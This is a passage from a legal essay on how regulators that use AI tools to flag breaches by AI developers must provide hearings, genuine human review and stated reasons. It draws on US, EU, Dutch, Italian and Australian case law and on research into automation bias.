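Mayer Brown's *Technology in disputes* (2025) reports that the government's consultation concerned criminal proceedings. A British fine on an AI developer, however, would normally be a civil matter. According to Parallel Parliament, Arbuthnot asked the minister to follow up the issue in the civil rules.

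Proposed Rule 707 of the Federal Rules of Evidence would require US federal courts to test machine-generated evidence offered without a human expert as they test expert testimony, such as by asking whether the method is reliable and suits the facts. The drafting committee discussed the proposal on 7 May 2026, according to its chair's report (Furman 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*). LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) says the committee decided to gather more views and that the American Bar Association opposes the rule as redundant. *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, from LCJ, a group that lobbies on court procedure, mentions a symposium planned for October on whether the rule is needed. Even if adopted, the rule would not bind agency hearings or California's state courts, where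 SB 53 cases belong.

### Written replies, witnesses and rival experts

A written reply is enough for Brackwater, because one signed file settles the dispute. It works less well when two experts disagree about why a model failed a test, because an official who misunderstands page 30 of the reply cannot ask what it means. In EU competition cases, a company can ask for an oral hearing, but the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models provide only for written observations.

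The best European guide is *Jussila v. Finland* (2006), in which a taxpayer wanted an oral hearing to question the tax inspector about a surcharge of about €300. The European Court of Human Rights held that a written procedure was fair, because he could answer the inspector's report on paper and the sum was small. A €15 million fine over a disputed test is a very different case. The Commission could answer that the EU courts can hear witnesses later, and the Court of Justice has held in cartel cases that a company has no right to cross-examine witnesses during the Commission's own procedure.

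American law gives a party more opportunity to ask questions, but the party has to request it. In *Richardson v. Perales* (1971), Pedro Perales claimed disability benefits for a back injury, and the agency relied on written reports by doctors who had examined him. His lawyer objected that he could not cross-examine the reports. The Supreme Court held 6–3 that the reports could be substantial evidence despite being hearsay, partly because Perales had not used his right to subpoena the doctors.

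An agency will cite *Perales* when it submits an analyst's written report on a tool's output. The case is weaker support than it looks. The Court trusted the reports because independent doctors had examined the patient and largely agreed, whereas the analyst works for the accuser and the "examination" may be a model's reading of a file. But a developer that never asks for the analyst may lose the argument, as Perales did. It should request the analyst as a witness before the deadline and say what it wants to ask. Useful questions are factual, such as how many pages went into the tool (the answer would end Brackwater's case), how many times it was run, who chose the threshold and whether anyone opened the original.

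An agency can decide some issues from documents and hold a hearing on the others. In a 2009 Medicare dispute, described in a decision on the website of the US health department (HHS), the provider agreed to let the judge decide from documents alone whether Medicare covered the sampled ambulance trips. The hearing, held partly by telephone, was for expert testimony on the sampling. An AI regulator could likewise decide the issue of the missing chapters from documents and hold an afternoon's hearing on the disputed test.

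Hiring experts doesn't guarantee that the developer will win. G2 Intelligence's *When Should Labs Fight Overpayment Determinations Based on Extrapolation of Claims?* (2015) reports that a federal court in Nebraska upheld an overpayment projection despite opinions from two statistical experts. Showing a departure from procedure may not be enough either. According to the Federal Bar Association's *CMS Makes Significant Changes in Statistical Sampling Methodology* (2019), a contractor's breach of Medicare's sampling manual does not necessarily invalidate the estimate. The developer's expert has to show that the mistake changed the result.

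If the two sides' experts run different prompts on different versions of the tool, their disagreement won't help resolve the dispute. Before testing, they should agree on the version, the settings, the number of runs and what result would change each side's mind. Afterward, they should list what they still dispute. If a company can't afford an expert, the agency can rerun the tool with the changes the company requests and send it all the outputs.

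### A right to contest, and the fear of delay

In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), the law professors Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban draw on the due process tradition to argue that American law should give individuals a right to contest significant decisions that AI makes about them. Most American proposals at the time relied on checking systems before use, and Kaminski and Urban wanted individual challenges as well. They also argue that the right achieves little until someone designs a procedure for using it. They sort the possible designs by whether they use precise rules or open standards, and by whether they only set a procedure or also define what should count as a good challenge.

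The article is about individuals, and its concern for dignity matters less for a company, but its point about design carries over well. The EU gives AI developers precise procedural rules, such as 21 days and 50 pages, and a broad standard in the Charter's right to be heard. Neither specifies what an official should do when a developer proves that the tool read an incomplete file. A regulator could write its own rule that if the input was wrong, it withdraws the accusation and starts again from the correct file.

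Officials may object that rich companies would use such rights to stall. A developer with hundreds of lawyers could challenge every prompt, demand reruns and keep a dangerous model on sale in the meantime. The European Commission's case against the chipmaker Intel lends some support to this worry. The Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion in 2009, and the main litigation ended only in 2024. But Intel won, largely because the EU courts found errors in the Commission's calculation of whether an equally efficient rival could have matched Intel's discounts, and those errors were partly responsible for the delay.

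The AI rules already limit stalling before a decision. When a provider asks for more time, the Commission must consider whether an extension would harm the investigation. If the provider sues, the time limit for fining it pauses until the court case ends. If the model is dangerous, the Commission can seek interim measures before the dispute over test scores is resolved.

Experience elsewhere also suggests that courts can cope with testing computer evidence. Arbuthnot told the Lords, citing a letter from the minister, that France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and that Germany requires systems to pass formal test protocols before anyone relies on their output. He said their criminal processes "have not ground to a halt". This is a politician's comparison rather than a study of delays, but it counts against the claim that such tests must paralyse enforcement.

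A regulator can reduce the problem further by matching its effort to how detailed the objection is. It should offer a rerun or a second reading within days to a developer that names a specific error and attaches evidence, and a short written answer to one that only says AI is unreliable. For most input errors, a one-page form would be enough for the complaint process that ACUS recommends.

Even with these protections, developers with more money have an advantage. An agency that expects a five-year fight with a large developer and a quick payment from a small one has a reason to pursue the small one, whatever its tool has flagged. The agency should record how often large and small developers contest flags and how often they win. If large companies overturn half of the flags they challenge and small ones rarely reply, many of the small companies' unanswered flags are probably wrong too, and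 officials should recheck them before imposing fines.

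## Keeping the decision with a human official

The official who rechecked Brackwater's flag read all 200 pages and wrongly agreed with the tool, but did form a view of the case. Another official might approve a queue of 56 draft findings in a morning without forming one. The signature on the file would be the same in both cases, so a developer facing a fine has good reason to ask how its case was reviewed.

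In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the Supreme Court held that "the one who decides must hear." The US Secretary of Agriculture had cut the fees that livestock agents could charge at the Kansas City stockyards in 1933, and the agents alleged that he had signed the order without hearing or reading the evidence. The Court allowed assistants to sift and summarise the evidence, so long as the Secretary considered it himself. A language model can probably do the sifting on the same condition. But when the case came back in 1941, the Court said that the agents' lawyers should never have questioned the Secretary about how he had studied the record. A company therefore has a right to have the decision-maker consider the evidence, but hardly any way to check whether that happened.

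The EU has a similar rule for its most senior decision-makers. In *Commission v BASF* (1994), a cartel case about PVC plastic, the Court of Justice held that the commissioners must collectively adopt both the ruling and the reasons for it, and that staff may afterwards correct only spelling and grammar. The Commission imposes the fines under Article 101 of the AI Act, so the rule presumably covers them. In practice, commissioners vote on a text that officials wrote, so if anyone checks the tool's work, it will be one of those officials.

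Requiring an official's signature may not guarantee meaningful review, as a recent American tax case shows. A revenue agent proposed a penalty against Computer Sciences Corp. that came to $45.6 million. The agent's supervisor signed the proposal the day it arrived, then approved the penalty in writing three more times. The company argued that the supervisor had not meaningfully reviewed the penalty because he had never considered its main defence. The Tax Adviser's *IRS met written-supervisory-approval requirement for penalty* reports that the Tax Court rejected this argument in 2025. The statute requires written approval, and the judge refused to inquire into how much time or effort went into it.

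Agencies will be inclined to give that ruling too much weight. It interprets one tax statute, and a careless approval could do only limited harm in that case because the Tax Court would decide for itself whether the company owed the penalty. Where a court instead defers to the agency's findings, the official's review may be the only careful review the case gets.

### *Loomis* and the secret score

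The best-known American ruling on a computer-generated score is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). It was a sentencing case, and appeal courts defer to sentencing judges and rarely disturb a sentence. Prosecutors charged Loomis with five counts over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent.

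Before sentencing, the corrections department gave the judge a background report with scores from COMPAS, a program made by Northpointe. COMPAS uses a defendant's criminal file and an interview to rate, from one to ten, the risk of misconduct before trial, of any reoffending and of violent reoffending. Loomis scored high on all three. The prosecutor cited the scores, although the report included a warning that they were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community, ruled out probation, and imposed six years in prison and five years of supervision.

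Northpointe treated its method as a trade secret, so neither Loomis nor the judge knew how the program weighed its inputs. Loomis made three due process arguments.

The defendant first argued that he had a right to be sentenced on accurate information and could not check a secret calculation. The court answered that the report listed 21 questions with his answers, such as his 12 earlier arrests, and that he could correct any wrong answers. It added that he could use other facts to argue that the score was wrong. This protection is limited, since a defendant who can check every input still can't detect a bad weighting.

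He also argued that the score described a group, while he was entitled to an individual sentence. COMPAS compares a defendant with people who have similar histories, and a defence expert testified that the judge didn't know which state those people came from. The court agreed that a sentence based mainly on such a score would raise due process problems. But it thought the score was useful as one factor among several because judges could overrule it, and noted that the corrections department expected its own staff to disagree with the tool in about 10 per cent of cases.

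Finally, Loomis objected that COMPAS took account of his sex. Because its method was secret, the two sides couldn't agree on how it did so. The court reasoned that a tool that ignored sex would misjudge both men and women, because men reoffend more often. It also found that Loomis had not proved that the judge relied on his sex.

The court allowed the score but limited it. Judges may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it may not be the determinative factor in deciding whether an offender can safely live in the community under supervision. The judge must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. And every background report with a COMPAS score must carry written warnings that:

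- the vendor keeps the method secret;
- the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals;
- some studies have asked whether the tool rates minority offenders too high;
- nobody has yet validated it on a Wisconsin population;
- its makers built it for the corrections department, not for sentencing.

Loomis lost because the sentencing judge later said the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without COMPAS. The higher court accepted this and concluded that the judge had given the score little or no weight. I doubt many judges or officials would say otherwise when asked afterwards. Chief Justice Roggensack added that a court may consider such a score but may not rely on it. Justice Abrahamson complained that counsel could answer few of the court's questions about how COMPAS works, and that her colleagues had refused Northpointe's offer of a brief explaining it.

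The warnings drew the most criticism. An unsigned comment in the Harvard Law Review, *State v. Loomis* (2017), called them ineffective. The warnings say that studies have "raised questions" but not how serious the questions are, so a judge can't tell how far to discount the score. Most judges couldn't work that out alone. People's judgments also tend to shift towards a number they have seen, even when they know it is weak evidence, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Another critique, *Algorithmic Injustice*, argues that the court misapplied its precedents and offered little beyond warning labels. The US Supreme Court asked for the federal government's views on Loomis's petition, as SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin* records, and declined in June 2017 to hear the case.

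An agency will stretch *Loomis* by citing it for the idea that a secret score is acceptable as one factor among several. Loomis had already pleaded guilty, and the score helped a judge forecast his behaviour, whereas the flag against Brackwater concerns whether it broke the law at all. The court also relied heavily on Loomis's chance to check the inputs, and the input is what went wrong for Brackwater. The demand for independent reasons helps Brackwater too, because an official who reads the same shortened copy has not supplied any.

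### The EU line: *SCHUFA* and *Ligue des droits humains*

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) has looked more closely at what happens after an automated tool produces a result. *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as *SCHUFA* after the German credit agency involved, began when a lender refused a loan to someone whom SCHUFA had scored badly. The applicant asked how SCHUFA had reached the score, and the agency explained only in outline, citing trade secrecy. It argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

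The judges disagreed. They held that producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if a third party "draws strongly" on it to grant, refuse or end a contract, as quoted in the National Law Review. Otherwise the applicant could be left without an explanation, because the lender couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated and the agency would owe no explanation for a loan it hadn't refused. This was the Court's first interpretation of Article 22, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). The judges left the German court to determine whether national law contained a valid exception.

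They did not define "strongly." A lender that follows the score 95 times in 100 surely qualifies, but 70 times in 100 would be a hard case for a court.

The CJEU gave more detail on what a human reviewer has to do in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022). An EU directive requires airlines to send passengers' booking data to national police units, which check it against databases and preset criteria to find possible terrorists and serious criminals. A Belgian human rights group challenged the scheme. The court upheld it, but read the directive narrowly, so that the scheme depends on human review. It noted that in 2018 and 2019, officials found that at least five out of six people flagged by the automated check were wrong matches. Because there were so many false alarms, the court held that the system was suitable only if the human review worked properly.

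They required the unit to examine every match individually, by non-automated means. The unit needs clear, objective criteria for deciding whether a match is real and whether the result is discriminatory, and it must keep records of both the automated processing and the review. It may pass on a match only if the review leaves a reasonable suspicion. If the official's conclusion differs from the automated result, the authorities that act on the match must give preference to the official's. A court reviewing a later decision must be able to examine the criteria and how the program works.

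The directive refers to "pre-determined" criteria, which the Court read as ruling out self-learning systems that can change their own criteria, or the weight they give them, without human intervention or review. The Court also reasoned that with an opaque system, it might be impossible to understand why the program had produced a match, which would make the human review pointless and deprive the person of an effective remedy.

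A language model with fixed weights doesn't rewrite its own criteria between files, so a regulator's document reader could pass the literal test. If the vendor changes those criteria by updating a hosted model, and nobody at the agency checks the new version, the arrangement is much closer to what the Court ruled out. Opacity is a concern in both cases. When the model flags a missing chapter, an official can check the file. When it judges a risk assessment "inadequate", the official has only the model's explanation, which may not reflect how it reached that verdict.

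### What a company can take from these cases

Very little carries over directly to companies, because Article 22 does not cover them and the passenger case rests mostly on privacy rights, which companies hold in a weaker form.

Brackwater can still use the reasoning about remedies under Article 47 of the Charter, because the argument that nobody can effectively challenge a match that can't be explained applies to companies as well as people. The AI Office would also find it awkward to defend a lighter standard of review for a €15 million fine than the one police must meet before they pass on a passenger's name. The Office's best answer is that Brackwater gets preliminary findings and a right to reply, while the passenger gets neither before the police act.

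The Commission is paying outside contractors to build tests and assess models. In *Meroni* (1958), the Court of Justice held that an EU institution may not delegate wide discretionary powers to private bodies. If a contractor reports that a developer's safeguards are insufficient, and officials copy that conclusion into their findings without examining it, the developer can cite *SCHUFA* to argue that the contractor made the decision, and *Meroni* to argue that the Commission could not delegate it. Nobody has yet tried this against an AI regulator, and it would fail if the officials could show that they had tested the report's reasoning.

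### Penalties nobody approved, and a letter nobody wrote

The law sometimes lets an agency impose a penalty without a human official's approval. US tax law requires a supervisor's written approval for most penalties but exempts those "automatically calculated through electronic means". Craig and Maria Walquist had deducted $87,648 from their 2014 income on the theory that dollars are not lawful money. An IRS program compared their return with other records, calculated the unpaid tax, added a 20 per cent penalty of $2,766 and sent them a letter. When they didn't reply, the program issued a formal notice that no examiner had read. In *Walquist v. Commissioner*, the court held that the penalty did not need a supervisor's approval. Tax Notes' *Tax Court Upholds Deficiencies, Imposes Frivolous Argument Penalty* (2019) reproduces the opinion.

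The judge explained that Congress had required approval to stop agents from threatening unjustified penalties as leverage in bargaining, a concern that doesn't apply to a program. The same year, the U.S. Tax Court applied the exemption to ATL & Sons Holdings, a company that had filed a return late.

The result is odd, because the penalty that no human considered needs the least human approval, but two things make it tolerable. The statute set both the threshold and the rate for the Walquists' penalty, so calculating it took only arithmetic. And under the IRS's manual, once a taxpayer challenges the penalty, an employee considers the reply and a supervisor must approve any penalty that remains. Michigan also treated silence as enough when it used its MiDAS system, but it was accusing people of fraud, which depends on intent.

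An AI regulator will find few penalties like that. Checking whether a developer published its training summary by the deadline is close to arithmetic, but deciding whether it was negligent, which matters under Article 101, takes judgment. The AI Act also has no exemption like the American one, so officials can't assume one.

An Australian case had a stranger result, after a taxpayer tried to hold the tax office to a computer-generated letter. Mr Pintarich owed about A$822,000 in tax and about A$344,000 in interest, according to Accountants Daily. In December 2014 the tax office wrote to him that a lump sum of A$839,115.43, including interest, would settle the debt if he paid by 30 January. He paid, and the office later said he still owed interest. An officer had produced the letter from a bulk template and couldn't change its wording or interest calculation. It carried a deputy commissioner's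 printed name but no signature. A senior official later called the affair a bad look, and an article about the case, *'It is a bad look'*, takes its title from that remark.

In the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of the three judges held that the tax office had never decided to waive the interest. In their view, a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and some outward sign of it, and nobody had gone through that process. The first judge had reasoned similarly, finding no sign of deliberation behind the tax office's letter (AUSPUBLAW, *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, 2018). Justice Kerr dissented, reasoning that the law had to recognise that agencies now make many decisions without any human thinking about the individual case. On 17 October 2018, the High Court refused to hear an appeal (The Tax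 Institute, 2018). *Deliberation and automation*, an academic article on the case, argues for a more flexible and modern reading of "decision".

The ruling could hurt or help a developer. Suppose a regulator's portal automatically emails Brackwater that its documentation is complete, Brackwater releases its model, and the regulator later opens a case. Under *Pintarich*, the regulator could argue that the email was not a decision. The same logic ought to defeat a fine that a program issued without an official considering it, since there would be no decision to enforce. Australia's parliament has passed laws in some fields that prevent this by treating a computer's output as an official's decision. Courts elsewhere are not bound by *Pintarich*, but a developer should still get any assurance it plans to rely on from a named official.

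### Do reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

Much of this law assumes that a person reviewing a tool's output will notice when it is wrong. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that rely on human oversight and concluded that the evidence didn't support them. He found that people were bad at judging when to overrule an algorithm. He also argued that promising human review let agencies justify using faulty tools and blame the reviewer afterwards. He proposed requiring agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt a tool. Karanicolas similarly told US agencies in 2024 that a "human in the loop" is an unsatisfactory safeguard because the review is not always meaningful.

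Green was writing before agencies had chatbots. Experiments published in 2025 mostly bear him out.

Qazi and colleagues gave six written cases to 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a course in using AI, and let them see ChatGPT's suggestions as they made their diagnoses. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the suggestions for three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73 per cent on average, against 85 per cent for those who saw only sound suggestions. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer over one's own knowledge or other evidence. The trial was small, but its subjects were trained professionals, which makes it harder for an agency to say that its own experts would do better.

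Beck, Eckman and colleagues ran a much larger experiment, *Bias in the Loop*, in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions in a data-labelling task. Participants who had to correct any suggestion they marked as wrong accepted more wrong suggestions, apparently because finding an error made work for them. Paying for accuracy made no significant difference. People who distrusted AI caught more errors than people who liked it.

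The European Commission's own Joint Research Centre tested about 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy on hiring and lending decisions. They were as likely to follow advice from a discriminatory AI as from one designed to be fair. The study is about bias, not missing chapters, but a reviewer who can't tell biased advice from fair advice is a weak safeguard.

The evidence is mixed. In *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analysed a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomly determined whether a judge saw a risk score before setting bail. Seeing the score did not significantly improve the judge's decisions, but the score alone would have done worse than the judge. The passenger-data reviewers, who were answering a fairly concrete question and knew that most matches were wrong, rejected at least five matches in six. That figure counts only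 the false matches they caught, not any they let through.

A more accurate tool may lead officials to review its flags less carefully. An official who finds that two of every three flags are wrong stays suspicious. If only one in 50 is wrong, the official may confirm dozens of correct flags in a row and hardly read the file with the wrong one.

### Marks of a real review

Since *Morgan*, American courts have rarely let lawyers question officials about how they reached a decision. But an agency can keep records that show whether its officials review flags or only sign them. The numbers below use the fictional regulator's 56 flags, of which 18 are right and 38 are wrong.

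An official who clears all 56 flags in a seven-and-a-half-hour day spends about eight minutes on each, while reading 200 pages at two minutes a page takes almost seven hours. Officials don't need to read a whole file to check whether it contains a particular chapter, so the agency should set an expected time for each kind of flag and look into reviews that take far less. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna, a private American health insurer, had rejected more than 300,000 claims picked out by a computer over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account.

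The system should log whether the reviewer opened the developer's original submission or only the tool's summary and converted text. If reviewers opened the original for only 11 of the 56 flags, the other 45 reviews could not have caught a conversion error. The system should also show the reviewer the page counts of the original and the converted text side by side.

Officials who review these 56 flags properly should reject about 38 of them, or 68 per cent. If they reject only 5, at least 33 of the 51 they confirm are wrong. The 10 per cent overrule rate that Wisconsin expected of its corrections staff would be a sign of poor review here, though it would be about right for a tool that is correct nine times in ten. An agency therefore can't interpret its overrule rate until it has separately measured the tool's precision, the share of flags that are correct. If it measures precision by counting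 how often reviewers agree with the tool, a reviewer who agrees with everything will make the tool look perfect.

A regulator can measure how much the tool's flags influence its officials. It takes the 56 flagged files, mixes them with some unflagged ones, and randomly chooses 28 of the 56 to go to reviewers without the flag. Suppose the reviewers find a breach in 24 of the 28 files where they saw the flag and in 10 of the 28 where they didn't. If the flag had no effect, chance would produce a gap that wide less than one time in a thousand. The flag would therefore account for about 14 of the 24 breach findings in the files where reviewers saw it.

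The agency can test an official's review by planting ten flags that it knows to be false, using invented files so that no real company gets a letter. An official who normally catches nine errors in ten would catch six or fewer only about one time in 80. After one bad result, the agency should talk with the official. If the whole team scores that badly, the agency should stop treating the team's review as a safeguard until it has fixed the cause.

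**Authority.** Officials who can see that a flag is wrong must also be able to reject it, and the Beck experiment suggests that the effort this takes matters. If confirming a flag takes one click and rejecting it takes a 40-minute memo, rejecting the 38 bad flags takes more than three working days. Confirming and rejecting a flag should require the same amount of writing. The agency should also track how often managers reinstate a flag that a reviewer rejected, and whether they opened the file first. A monthly target for findings would defeat these measures, because every rejected flag would count against the person who rejected it.

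The agency can produce these figures easily, since most of them come from logs that its software could keep anyway. A developer should ask for them when it asks for the file. The Commission may object that they are internal. That objection is reasonable for the scores of individual officials, but weaker for team totals if the Commission's case depends on its claim that a person checked.

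## Writing reasons for a finding that a machine produced

An official who has reviewed a flag properly and still thinks the developer broke the law has to write a decision that explains why. If a language model played a part, someone reading that decision might want any of three explanations:

- why the developer broke the law, which means naming the duty, the facts and the reason the developer's reply didn't change the result;
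- why the agency trusts the tool, which means describing how the agency tested it and how often it is wrong;
- how the tool reached its output, which means identifying what in the file set off the flag.

These explanations serve different purposes, though people often treat them as one thing called "transparency". Brackwater can't use a page of error rates to find out what its file lacks, and a judge who reads the model's own account of a flag still won't know whether the model works well. An agency can therefore give one explanation in full and still lose because the law required another.

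### American law and the reasons given at the time

In 1977 the US government ordered carmakers to fit either airbags or automatic seatbelts. The carmakers planned to use belts that passengers could easily detach, and in 1981 a new administration dropped the requirement because people might detach them. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), all nine Supreme Court justices held that this was arbitrary, because the agency had never considered requiring airbags alone. An agency has to look at the relevant data and show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". That case concerned a rule for a whole industry, but in *Allentown Mack* (1998) the Court applied the same requirement to a decision against a single company.

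An agency therefore always has to explain why it concluded that the developer broke the law. After a formal hearing, such as those the FTC holds, the Administrative Procedure Act requires findings and reasons on every material issue. If the finding depends on a tool's output, the agency also has to justify its trust in the tool, which the trucking agency failed to do when it could not explain why it had plotted a point at hour 17. No federal statute or Supreme Court decision generally requires an agency to explain how a tool works internally, but some lawyers still expect problems when an agency can't. Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* quotes Lauren McFerran, of the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, who thinks a "black box" could be a problem for a court checking whether an agency reasoned its way to a decision. She was speaking about rules,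 and no court has yet settled the point for an enforcement case against a developer.

The timing of an agency's reasons matters as much as their content. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the managers of a company had bought its shares while it was reorganising, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) refused to let them exchange those shares on the same terms as other holders. The SEC relied on earlier court rulings about managers' duties, but the Supreme Court found that those rulings didn't support the order. In court, the SEC's lawyers offered a better argument, based on the agency's own experience. The Court would not consider it because the SEC had not relied on it when it made the order.

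That rule matters more now that a language model can write a new justification in seconds. If an agency finds a violation based on an automated flag, and a newer model later produces a more convincing rationale, the agency's lawyers can't use that rationale to defend the original decision. But the agency can still reconsider the case and issue the same order with better reasons, as the SEC did before winning in the Supreme Court in 1947.

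*Chenery* has no role in a penalty case under California's SB 53, because there a judge makes the decision.

### The EU's duty to state reasons

Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires EU institutions to state the reasons for their legal acts, and Article 41 of the Charter makes this a right. The reasons must be clear enough for the company to understand the decision and for a court to review it. The institution must normally give them with the decision. In *Michel v Parliament* (1981), a recruitment case, the Court of Justice held that an institution can't fix a failure to give reasons by supplying them once the dispute is in court.

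The Commission also has to answer the company's main arguments. It fined Elf Aquitaine over a cartel, relying on the presumption that a parent company controls a subsidiary it owns almost entirely. Elf Aquitaine gave a series of reasons why the presumption was wrong in its case, and the Commission replied with little more than denials. In 2011 the Court of Justice annulled the decision against Elf Aquitaine for lack of reasons. Officials who use a language model to draft replies to a developer's arguments should keep this case in mind, because models are very good at writing paragraphs that sound like answers but dismiss a point without dealing with it.

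If the Commission relies on a tool's output in a decision, it has to explain why that output is reliable, and after *UPS* it has to show the company the method before deciding. Neither the treaty nor the rules for general-purpose models mentions how a tool reached its result. Article 86 of the AI Act gives a right to an explanation, but only for decisions based on certain listed high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or lending. A tool that reads companies' filings is probably not on the list.

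### *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*: explaining a score

The fullest European ruling on explaining how a tool reached its output is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a data protection case. A mobile phone company refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's software had rated her a poor credit risk. Dun & Bradstreet claimed trade secrecy and told her only that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. The score it disclosed to her suggested that her credit was very good.

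The Vienna court enforcing CK's rights appointed an expert, who wanted Dun & Bradstreet to hand over CK's data, the formula, the value it had given her on each factor, and the bands within which different data earn the same value. CK would also have received a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so she could check whether the company was telling the truth.

The Court of Justice of the European Union held that CK had a right to know, in plain and concise language, "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a formula nor a description of every step would be enough, because most people couldn't understand either. The Vienna court could accept an explanation from the company of how far different data would have changed the result. In its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice went slightly further than the judgment,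 saying that she must be able to understand both which data the company used and how it used them, but the release isn't binding.

The Court held that a company can't refuse access simply by claiming a trade secret. It has to give the allegedly secret material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court also held that EU law precludes an Austrian law that, as a rule, denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

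Brackwater can't use this right because only individuals have it. It could still argue that Articles 41 and 47 of the Charter require something similar when a decision rests on a tool's output, and two parts of the judgment would help. The first is the idea of explaining a result by what would have changed it. "The tool would not have flagged your file if it had contained evaluation results" is short, useful and easy to test. The second is the word "actually". Dun & Bradstreet had given CK an account that didn't fit the result, and the judges said that it had to explain the difference. An agency that passes on a rationale written by a language model may also be giving an account that doesn't fit the result, without knowing it.

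The trade secret procedure is harder to copy because it depends on a neutral authority that can examine the secret, whereas the Commission both investigates and decides its own cases. If a vendor's secret prevents disclosure, only the EU courts can weigh the competing interests independently.

### AERIUS and the missing assumptions

The Dutch government required officials to use software called AERIUS when deciding whether a farm or factory would deposit too much nitrogen on protected natural areas. The Raad van State (Council of State, 2017), the Netherlands' highest general administrative court, heard an environmental group's challenge to permits for six farms near protected peatland. The permits relied on a national programme that predicted how much nitrogen levels would fall and allocated part of that reduction to new projects.

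The judges saw that partly automated decisions could become a "black box" for anyone who wanted to contest them, which would put the two sides on an unequal footing. They ordered the responsible ministers to publish their choices, data and assumptions fully, in good time and without being asked, so that people could check the material or hire someone to check it.

The judges then applied this test to the forecasts. Under the programme, nitrogen deposition was forecast to fall by 385 moles per hectare per year between 2012 and 2030, with 315 of that coming from existing policies and cleaner technology. But ammonia concentrations in the air had stopped falling in about 2000. The provincial government said it had taken this into account, but nothing in the documents showed how. It also said it had built in a safety margin by assuming economic growth of 2.5 per cent a year. The programme documents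 did not give the growth rate actually expected, so nobody could work out the size of the margin. The judges found the reasoning not clear enough on both points and gave the ministers a chance to repair it.

Tilburg University's *Algorithmic government* quotes the law professor Jurgen Goossens, who called the AERIUS case a red flag because the minister "could not explain the system". AERIUS was an ordinary calculator, far simpler than a language model, but the government had difficulty explaining the assumptions people had fed into it. An AI regulator also relies on many assumptions, such as the base rate of breaches and the threshold for a flag.

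A second AERIUS ruling, in 2018, limited the duty. According to *Netherlands* (Verboeket and van den Brink, 2026), the duty mainly covers data specific to the decision, and the agency need not publish every item of that data if it makes its choices clear. It has to provide the general dataset only if someone says they need it for an appeal, and they should be as specific as they can. Under this ruling, the agency would give Brackwater the 200-page copy without being asked, and would provide the test files behind the tool's error rate if Brackwater explained why it needed them.

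Dutch courts base this duty on the obligations to give reasons and to take due care, which protect companies as well as individuals. The SyRI judgment, by contrast, relied on the right to private life. The AERIUS rule binds Dutch authorities, including any that enforce the AI Act, but not the AI Office.

### Italy and the teachers sent far from home

In 2015 Italy's education ministry used an algorithm to assign thousands of newly hired teachers to posts. Some ended up in distant provinces or at a school level they had not asked for, while colleagues with lower rankings got what they wanted. Nobody could tell the affected teachers why. On 8 April 2019 the Italian Council of State held in judgment no. 2270 that this lack of explanation alone made the procedure unlawful. Desantis (2019), in *L'algoritmo nelle procedure valutative della P.A*, explains that the court treated the algorithm as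 a computerised administrative act, so people must be able to know the rule it contains.

Three more judgments followed in December 2019, nos. 8472 to 8474. The judges accepted algorithms in public decisions, provided that people can know and understand the rule, a human can check and overturn the result, and the algorithm doesn't discriminate. They also addressed secrecy, saying that a company that supplies software for the exercise of public power accepts the transparency that comes with it.

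Filodiritto's *Law and Policy of the Media in a Comparative Perspective* describes the Council's rulings as a U-turn from the "anti-technological" approach of a regional tribunal in Rome. The rulings have lasted. In 2022 a court in Campania considered a case in which an agency had used an algorithm to recalculate a mountain farmer's payments and demanded some of the money back. According to Chambers and Partners, the court took the view that using an algorithm can't lower the protection that ordinary administrative law gives, and that it places a firm duty on the agency to explain itself. Demanding repayment is much closer to imposing a fine than assigning a teaching post is. The doctrine covers only exercises of public power, which a fine on an AI developer plainly is. Marongiu notes that a 2023 ruling sent disputes over software for placing substitute teachers to the ordinary courts because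 the ministry was acting as an employer.

Iorio (2026) discusses these requirements under the name "algorithmic legality" and considers human oversight indispensable. A language model is hard to reconcile with them. The ministry could have written down its placement rule in a few pages, but nobody can write down the rule by which a language model classifies a risk assessment as inadequate. An Italian authority could probably use a model to find files worth reading, but would struggle to defend a finding that consisted of the model's output.

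| | Why the developer broke the law | Why the agency trusts the tool | How the tool reached its output |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal agency | Always | If the finding relies on the output | No general duty |
| European Commission | Always | If the decision relies on the output | No express duty; a company can argue for one from the Charter |
| EU data protection law | Outside its scope | Outside its scope | Yes, in plain language, but only for people |
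| Netherlands | Always | Yes, including choices, data and assumptions | Enough to show how the data led to the decision |
| Italy | Always | Yes | Yes, people must be able to know the rule |

### Does the agency need a "glass box"?

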